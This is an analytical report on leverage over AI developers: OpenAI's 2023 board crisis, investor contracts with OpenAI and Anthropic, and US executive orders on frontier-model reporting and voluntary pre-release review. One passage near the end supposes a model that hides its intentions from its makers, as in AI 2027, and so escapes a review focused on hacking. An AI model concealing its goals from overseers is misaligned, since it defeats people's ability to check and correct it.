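It is harder to tell how much of the revolt was loyalty. In an interview that appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that many employees were frightened of Altman, having seen him retaliate against critics. She also said that from early on people inside the company heard of only two possibilities, Altman's immediate return on his own terms or the destruction of OpenAI. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, agreed that the board should resign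 but did not sign the letter, and reported pressure to do so. Taylor answered Toner by citing the 95% figure. But signing an open letter is not anonymous, and employees might have signed out of affection, out of fear, or because they wanted OpenAI to survive.

The share sale was another plausible reason for employees to want the company back intact. They were about to sell some of their stakes at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team* put key staff's holdings at over $10 million each. Toner also thought this money influenced some of them. The money does not explain Friday's resignations, because Brockman and the researchers who left with him put their own stakes at risk before anyone had offered to replace those stakes.

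Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to quit credible. Without it, other employers would have taken many of them, but several hundred people would have had no obvious place to go together. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports Nadella's testimony that he was trying to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. But Microsoft already ran OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, and no rival could have promised the whole staff a way to continue the same work by Monday. If Nadella had backed Murati and declined to hire anyone, the directors might well have lasted longer. Whether they would have won is less clear, given how many people were ready to leave before he made the offer.

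**The board's poor explanation and preparation** made it easy for others to side with Altman. Nadella said the directors never gave him a specific reason for the firing. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal was not about "malfeasance" or about financial, business, safety or security practices (Axios, quoted in Tsai 2023). Even Shear, whom the directors had just hired, said an investigation of how they had fired Altman was one of his first priorities, PYMNTS reported.

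The participants disagree about how careful the directors were. The board's statement referred to a "deliberative review process", and Toner described several weeks of intensive discussion. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode, found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. These accounts can all be true if the directors spent weeks deciding whether to fire Altman and hardly any time on what would happen next.

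The board had certainly misjudged the staff. Keach Hagey wrote in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, drawn from her book *The Optimist*, that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. Under oath, he said instead that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". In both accounts, he was wrong about some 700 people. The independent directors were in a worse position to know how employees would react, since they were seldom in the office and had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

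Publishing the evidence would also have been difficult. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her account with the other people it named because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." When the *New York Times* reported that Murati's concerns had contributed to the firing, she played them down. In recorded testimony played to the jury in 2026, she said that Altman had at times been deceptive and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Saying so publicly two and a half years earlier, when she was running the company for the directors, would have helped them a great deal. She was their main witness, and they could hardly make their case in public without her.

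**Altman's network** probably affected the settlement more than it contributed to the board's defeat. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", though this is second-hand. In a message to staff on his return, which OpenAI published, Altman thanked Taylor, Summers, the former congressman Will Hurd and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, for putting their lives on hold to help. Staff had already suggested Taylor and Hurd as directors in their letter. Such contacts made it possible to find a new board in two days, but little evidence suggests they changed the old directors' minds.

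Of these explanations, the combination of the staff's threat and Microsoft's offer fits the timing best. Together they left the board with no workable alternative to reinstating Altman, and because the directors stayed silent, few employees had a reason not to join the threat. Sutskever's testimony supports this explanation. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported that he told the court he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and described his change of sides as "a Hail Mary". The staff were pivotal as a group, though no single employee was, since the threat would have been just as serious with 729 signatures as with 730.

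### What the old directors got in return

The campaign group Public Citizen told California's attorney general that directors seemed to have lost their seats for trying to do their job, which suggested that the nonprofit was the junior partner. Altman's testimony supports this. He said one of his conditions for returning was that the old board be replaced by one that would "work with me".

But Altman did not get everything he or the staff had asked for. The staff had demanded that every director resign, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats. Altman also had to accept an inquiry into the events that led to his dismissal, with Summers as one of the people judging him. Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the plan was too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he warned Altman in a text on Tuesday, calling Summers "mercurial". Altman replied that "it's bullshit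 but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could accept it. People rarely complain in private about concessions that don't matter to them, so these messages are good evidence that the old board still had some leverage.

The same conversation shows how far Microsoft's influence went. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a less redacted version, in which Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged objecting to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's directors were free to ignore his views. Summers' appointment went ahead despite Smith's objection, which partly supports his account. Microsoft therefore could not veto appointments to the new board, although anyone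 in Altman's position would have been reluctant to annoy the company holding 770 jobs open. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat.

The old directors' gains did not last long. Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry and hired WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor's board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

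WilmerHale also found that the firing arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner put more emphasis on safety, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which left the directors unable to tell whether those processes worked. The two accounts may describe the same events, since a board can lose trust in someone because of what he told it about safety, but outsiders cannot check because the report is unpublished. The people who commissioned the report had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

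After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Altman was still chief executive in 2026 and sat on the nonprofit board that oversees his work. When Musk's lawyer asked him in court whether he could fire himself, he eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### What a board would have needed to win

The directors most urgently needed a successor whom the senior researchers would follow. Murati had less than a day to prepare and lasted two days in the job. A chief executive who wanted the post and had the managers' support would have given employees an alternative to Altman's return or the company's collapse.

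They also needed a case that employees could examine, preferably from outside lawyers who had questioned the witnesses and heard Altman's side. They needed Microsoft to stay neutral for a few weeks, too. Nadella's main worry was continuity, and he thought the board should have called OpenAI's largest investor before the firing. Waiting until after the share sale would also have helped. The directors had been discussing the dismissal for at least a month, and *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on Toner's interview, questions why they had not used the time to prepare better or pick a better date.

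Toner's defence is that preparation would have alerted Altman. She and her colleagues were sure that if he suspected anything, he would do everything he could to undermine the board before it could vote, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. This argument is serious because the majority could not lose a single vote, and Sutskever had himself at one point supported removing Toner from the board. Altman might have heard about a call to Nadella within the hour, and the board could not have hidden an inquiry involving dozens of employees.

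As a compromise, the board could have suspended Altman first and investigated afterwards. The directors would still have needed only four votes and a day of secrecy, but they could have promised staff an answer by a fixed date, and undecided employees could have waited for it. Altman could still have phoned people during the suspension, and Microsoft could have made the same offer. The committee in *AI 2027* that votes to slow down can at least count on public support. OpenAI's directors had a complaint about their chief executive's honesty that they would not explain, and nearly everyone they needed to carry out their decision wanted him back.

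## What cloud companies and other investors can make AI developers do

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back. It was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied nearly all its computing power. Amazon and Google similarly invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. From 2023 to 2026, these companies had the most influence over where developers bought computing power, who could sell the developers' models, and how they and the developers shared the income. They also had some influence over OpenAI's governance. There is much less evidence that they changed a decision about safety or the release of a model.

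### What the contracts allow

An investor can own a large part of a company and have no say in who runs it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders have a single share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust chooses the majority of the board. Partners with non-voting shares can block almost nothing. They can refuse to buy more shares, but that is a serious threat only if no other investor will buy them.

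Some investors pay in cloud credits, which the developer can spend only in the investor's own data centres. This keeps the developer as a customer and returns the investment as sales. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes loans that cover the rent on Broadcom's equipment and never pay out in cash.

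Investors who pay in instalments can also delay the next one. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more to Anthropic in steps of $5 billion, as computing capacity under their contracts reaches agreed milestones, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Google can defer part of its promised funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. (Zinner puts Google's remaining commitment at up to $20 billion, while Rijo says the targets can apply to $30 billion.)

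Under exclusive hosting, a developer may run or sell its models only on the investor's cloud. The investor can then block sales through a competitor, and if the investor runs short of machines, the developer is delayed too. A right of first refusal on new compute is weaker because the developer can look elsewhere, though it must offer the contract to the investor before signing with anyone else. This slows the developer down, and rivals have less reason to bid when the investor can match their offer.

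A revenue share gives the investor a percentage of sales but no control over what the developer sells. A licence to use the models strengthens the investor's bargaining position, because the investor has less to lose in a dispute if it can keep running the models afterwards.

The clauses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people at most kinds of work, originally favoured the developer. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. In principle, the board could cut its biggest investor off from new technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI.

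Developers also promise to buy minimum amounts of compute and to pay for it whether or not they use it. Such a promise can tie a developer to a supplier for years after exclusivity ends.

Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, found many of these terms in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their January 2025 report warned that the deals could make it costly for developers to change cloud provider, give investors sensitive information about the developers, and affect other companies' access to compute and engineers. The staff did not find that any of the investors had broken the law.

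### How Microsoft gave up exclusivity

Microsoft started with strong rights over OpenAI's technology and gave up many of them in about fifteen months.

| | Before 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI gets compute | Through Microsoft only | Anywhere, but it must buy $250 billion more from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Anywhere, with Microsoft as "primary" cloud partner |
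| Where OpenAI sells access to its models for use in other software | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, though products come to Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models | Exclusive, without AGI | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 and covers later models | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Tied to AGI | Ends when a panel verifies AGI | Ends in 2030 or at a cap, whatever happens with AGI |

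Microsoft first loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity on 21 January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate, its plan for giant data centres with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft allowed OpenAI to get new capacity elsewhere but kept a right of first refusal. OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft seemed ready to build, so insisting on exclusivity would have put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at risk.

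Microsoft was in a stronger position in the talks about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. SoftBank had made $22.5 billion in funding for OpenAI conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Microsoft could therefore put that funding at risk just by delaying its consent.

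Both sides had good reasons to settle, though. Without a deal, Microsoft would have kept exclusive rights over a partner that was struggling to raise money, and OpenAI's board could have ended those rights by declaring AGI. The old contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* recounts.

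Microsoft and OpenAI reached a deal on 28 October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it now had about 27% of the new OpenAI corporation, worth roughly $135 billion, and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end the revenue share on its own. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI got its restructuring and no longer had to offer Microsoft new compute contracts first. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on how OpenAI could raise capital.

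OpenAI could not have restructured on these terms without Microsoft's agreement. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, also had the power to hold up the plan. In May 2025, after talks with their offices, OpenAI dropped an earlier version that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The investors' influence is easiest to see in the price and timing. The attorneys general probably did more than the investors to keep the nonprofit in charge.

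The October agreement still reserved some sales for Azure. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon's cloud the only outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On 27 April Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.

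Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, so suing it would have been odd. In return for its consent, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the rate remains 20% but the total is capped. Particle News, a news digest and a relatively weak source, puts the cap at $38 billion. If that is right, the payments will stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue subject to the share.

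Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, so investors apparently thought the company had given up more than it gained. The AGI panel had protected Microsoft's revenue share for only six months before the new terms made that protection unnecessary.

### Anthropic's many backers

Anthropic took money from both Google and Amazon early on, and made an agreement with Microsoft in November 2025. Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) lists commitments of up to $40 billion from Google, $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia. OpenAI has also taken on more investors. Amazon completed its $50 billion investment by the end of July 2026 and held about 5% of OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion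 for OpenAI*.

Anthropic's filings give unusually exact figures for what it owes in return. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimums Anthropic must pay the three largest cloud companies. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the stakes Anthropic projected for Amazon and Google just before its shares went on sale in November 2026.

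| Investor or supplier | Developer | Stake | What the developer has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% (April 2026) | $250 billion of Azure services (October 2025) |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% (July 2026) | Two gigawatts of Trainium capacity (planned in February 2026) |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% (projected, November 2026) | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
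| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% (projected, November 2026) | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Undisclosed | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Anthropic | None listed | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but either side can leave early |

Amazon's projected stake is above the 12% limit in its contract with Anthropic, and Google's is just under its 14.99% limit. Zinner notes that each investor can waive its limit. The limits therefore look designed more to protect the investors, perhaps from competition regulators, than to protect Anthropic from the investors.

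On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised about $91.6 billion from the public. It had also sold $26.0 billion of shares without ordinary voting rights to its suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. These suppliers provided a bit more than a fifth of the new money. Anthropic could have done without any one of them, at least as a source of cash.

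### Whether the cloud companies are in control

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had to judge how much influence these investors had, because it can review a deal as a merger only if one company has gained enough influence over another. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI's policy but had not gained control of the company, taking into account the loosening of Microsoft's exclusivity that January. It had already declined to investigate Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google more deeply. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify for review, and in November it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

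Later events support the distinction between influence and control. If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, it would hardly have let OpenAI hand a new product to Amazon. Microsoft had enough leverage to get paid for giving up its rights, but it couldn't keep OpenAI from wanting to leave.

Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. It received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) puts the latest quarter's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an estimate in Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026). If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose a major customer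 and reduce the value of its stake in the company.

Amazon would face the same problem with Anthropic. It valued its stake at $190.4 billion in June 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*). By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum payments also make up about 19% of the contracted work that Amazon's cloud business has yet to deliver. A supplier with so much at stake can credibly threaten to bargain hard, but a threat to walk away is harder to believe.

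### Whether more suppliers made the developers independent

OpenAI and Anthropic have both become less dependent on any single company. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730 billion. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, more than OpenAI's latest commitment to Microsoft. The totals mix firm promises with upper limits, so they are a better guide to which suppliers OpenAI has chosen than to how much it will spend.

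However, both developers have exchanged one kind of dependence for another. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion or more, even if it loses its customers. It can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave whenever they like. If demand fell, Anthropic couldn't cut its largest bills as quickly.

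Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the rival developer xAI, can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full capacity, the contracts will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as its whole compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter of 2026, which averaged about $3.3 billion a month. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace that capacity. The lost income gives SpaceX a good reason not to cancel, but it competes with Anthropic and might want to harm it.

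The cloud companies that supply Anthropic's compute also sell its models. Their marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% a year earlier. Anthropic said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Using all three protects Anthropic if it has a dispute with one, but helps less with a chip shortage or a fall in demand, which would affect all three at once.

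### Safety, releases and governance

The two best-documented cases of investor influence are Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 and OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and both concern governance. SoftBank's condition and Microsoft's power to withhold consent gave OpenAI strong reasons to finish the restructuring and to compensate Microsoft for its consent. OpenAI's leaders wanted to restructure anyway, so the investors probably did not change that decision.

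In a smaller case, Microsoft's October 2025 announcement permitted OpenAI to publish "open weight" models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. This implies that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, though not completely, because OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August. The restriction may well have had a commercial purpose, since people who download a model don't need to rent it from Azure.

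The same announcement described a right that could matter more for safety. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can hide its best model from almost everyone outside the company. It would be harder to hide a model from an investor with access to internal models, although knowing about a dangerous model would not necessarily enable the investor to stop its use.

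In these episodes, no investor stopped a release because it was unsafe or forced one that the developer thought unsafe. But private pressure might leave no public trace, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it published, including the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends.

Those targets could affect Anthropic's safety decisions even if Google never mentioned safety. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for more testing and its revenue fell below the target, Google could defer its investment, while Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments on its cloud contracts. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, so Google has had little chance to use this leverage.

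Anthropic could now afford some delay in any case. At the end of September 2026 it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the November share sales added about $117.6 billion before fees. Its compute and infrastructure commitments for the following twelve months came to $69.8 billion. Anthropic may worry more about rivals than about investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unilaterally and expects to lose to competitors if it fails to automate its research.

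## Presidential orders on AI, their reversal and their return

An American president's leverage over AI developers is less durable than that of the cloud companies, which comes largely from contracts that run for years. A president can change federal policy on AI with one signature, but the next president can change it back just as fast. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June 2026 he set up a voluntary scheme with some of the same aims.

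### Why executive orders are easy to undo

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Congress doesn't vote on it, so only the president has to agree to it. Its authority must come from the Constitution or a law Congress has already passed, and the courts can block an order without that basis.

An order's policy can become harder to reverse if an agency turns it into a regulation. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them before it issues a final rule, and a later government has to go through similar steps to repeal it. So a president who expects to lose power and wants the policy to survive needs agencies to finish their rules early.

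### What Biden required and what the agencies finished

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it concerned the government's own work, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it that way in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The main exception was a reporting duty for AI developers.

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that the fictional President in *AI 2027* uses to shut down five companies' AI projects. Biden used it only to require reports. The Commerce Department was to collect them from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights,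 and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need roughly 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and ten thousand chips would need just under four months. By most estimates, no model had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order.

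In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Act to collect this information. A permanent rule took much longer. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how far each part of the order had progressed when Biden left office.

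| Part of Order 14110 | Progress by 20 January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on frontier models and large clusters | Rule proposed in September 2024, never final | Trump froze it |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers who train large models | Rule proposed in January 2024, never final | Trump froze it |
| Guidance on how federal agencies may use AI | Complete | Trump gave his budget director 60 days to revise it |
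| A federal guide to managing the risks of generative AI | Complete | ARI expected it to survive |
| A pilot scheme giving researchers computing power and data | Running, with an end date of January 2026 | ARI expected existing projects to continue |

The AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing frontier models, also survived the revocation of Biden's Order 14110. The Commerce Department had announced the institute a day after the order but created it under older powers. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the institute's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, so they didn't depend on the order either.

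### What ended on 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 and many of Biden's other orders within hours of returning to office. The same day he stopped agencies from issuing new rules until his appointees had reviewed them, which froze both unfinished reporting rules. Three days later he signed a second order, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, requiring officials to review every policy, directive and regulation that agencies had produced under Order 14110.

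In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Frazier (2025) observed that Trump kept an order from Biden's last days in office about energy for data centres, and suggested that he did so because he wanted the AI industry to grow. ARI judged that the revocation had limited immediate impact, since much of the work was either complete or had never taken effect.

A final rule might not have saved the reporting duty. It would have slowed Trump down, because his officials would have had to propose a repeal and take comments on it. But Congress can cancel recent regulations by simple majority, and Republicans controlled both chambers. The Commerce Department did not propose its rule until September 2024, so a final version would have been recent enough to cancel. To avoid that risk, the department would have had to finish the rule by about the middle of that year.

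Trump was pivotal in the revocation, because no law required it and nobody else could sign it. Frazier points out that he was also keeping a campaign promise, so his election had partly settled the choice. His opponent, Kamala Harris, was Biden's vice president and would very probably have kept the order. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes in total, and he would have lost the election without those three states. Their voters were therefore pivotal as a group, although probably few of them were thinking about AI reporting rules.

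Companies had less to do with the reversal. Tech groups had threatened to challenge Biden's order, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*, and some Republicans in Congress thought it misused the Defense Production Act. These complaints may have encouraged Trump to promise to revoke the order, but he didn't need the companies' help to do it.

### How hacking ability revived the idea

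For more than a year, Trump's policy was to remove restrictions on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the main steps, including a July 2025 plan to cut "onerous regulations" and a December 2025 order against state AI laws.

This began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger. The model also alarmed the intelligence agencies. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that OpenAI's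 release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, another model with strong hacking skills, deepened the concern.

Anthropic's lobbying probably does not explain the change, because the company was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract and had few allies in the White House. Officials were worried about what the model could do, and would have had similar worries about a model from a company they liked.

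White House officials drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before other partners received them. The officials consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several companies planned to send executives to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it hours beforehand.

### Who moved Trump in May

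Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead. He had an obvious interest in appearing to have made the decision himself, so this public remark can't establish whether someone else made it for him.

NOTUS reported that the White House withdrew the draft after David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, gave the same explanation in a note to clients, citing others' reports. Defense One attributed the withdrawal to broader industry complaints of overregulation. The accounts are compatible, since Sacks could have been passing on those complaints. They could also all come from the same few people, some of whom would have wanted credit for the withdrawal.

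Sacks objected before Trump cancelled, so his objection may have prompted the cancellation. Or Trump may have read the draft late and disliked it for reasons he had held since his campaign. Sacks no longer held the post from which he had overseen AI policy, so any influence he had depended on Trump's willingness to listen to him.

The biggest developers probably didn't want to block the order. They had been ready to attend the ceremony, and when Trump later signed a version, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. But some people in the industry had pushed to shorten the review from 90 days to 14.

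Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. BGR compared it with the May draft and found two notable differences. The government's early access had shrunk from up to 90 days to up to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce had gained a formal role in the consultations. The industry had asked for 14 days, so the change closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the draft and its request. Because participation was voluntary, the reduction mattered less to developers than it would have in a compulsory scheme.

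Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR who had been counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a battle by delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". As a lobbyist, Cooksey has reasons to tell clients that the fight isn't over, but the two texts support his reading better than the view that Sacks defeated the plan. If Sacks had kept quiet, Trump would probably have signed a voluntary scheme with a longer review 12 days earlier. Sacks and the companies that complained may have changed the timing and the length of the review, though it is hard to separate their influence, and none of them determined whether there would be a scheme.

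The officials who wanted the order have a better claim to decisive leverage. Bessent had warned the banks, and the order lists his department first among those that were to design the framework, ahead of the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. This suggests, but does not prove, that he helped keep the idea alive after 21 May. Trump remained pivotal throughout because he could have shelved the draft.

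The models' hacking abilities can't be pivotal in this sense, because they were not a choice that anyone could have made differently that spring. But they did change the consequences of each choice. In January 2025, Trump could drop federal oversight of frontier models with no visible risk. By May 2026, a president who did nothing might have had to explain why a bank or a hospital network had gone down. Anthropic could have kept quiet about Mythos, but OpenAI's cyber model soon followed, so silence would probably have delayed the White House's decision by only weeks or months. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Order 14409 but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

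### How the voluntary review works

The full order appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
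3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. News reports often wrongly describe it as 30 days before public release.

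Biden's order imposed a duty on companies that trained models with more than a published amount of computing power, so developers could calculate for themselves whether it applied to them. Trump's scheme is voluntary and depends on a secret test of a model's hacking ability, so developers have to ask the NSA whether it covers their models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes a shift from safety, such as whether a model's goals match human values, to security against cyberattacks. It also notes that the review could miss something important if a major developer stays out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the period is too short to find the risks. A model that hid its intentions from its makers, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, could fall outside that definition unless it also scored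 highly on the hacking test.

The agencies met or very nearly met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet to discuss it the next day, but wouldn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government hadn't published the framework ten weeks later.

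### Whether the scheme amounts to licensing

Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The White House repeated the point on social media, writing that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

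In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology site heise, expressed a similar suspicion in June with the word "voluntold", meaning volunteered by someone else.

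The order's wording gives developers only limited protection. The denial covers only what that one section authorises, so it doesn't stop the government from using other powers to hold up a release. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that felt coerced therefore couldn't sue officials simply for violating the order, though it could still argue that they had exceeded their legal powers.

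There is also some evidence that the government will use other powers. The Congressional Research Service mentioned in its July report that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may reasonably decide that the voluntary review is safer. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, including Anthropic.

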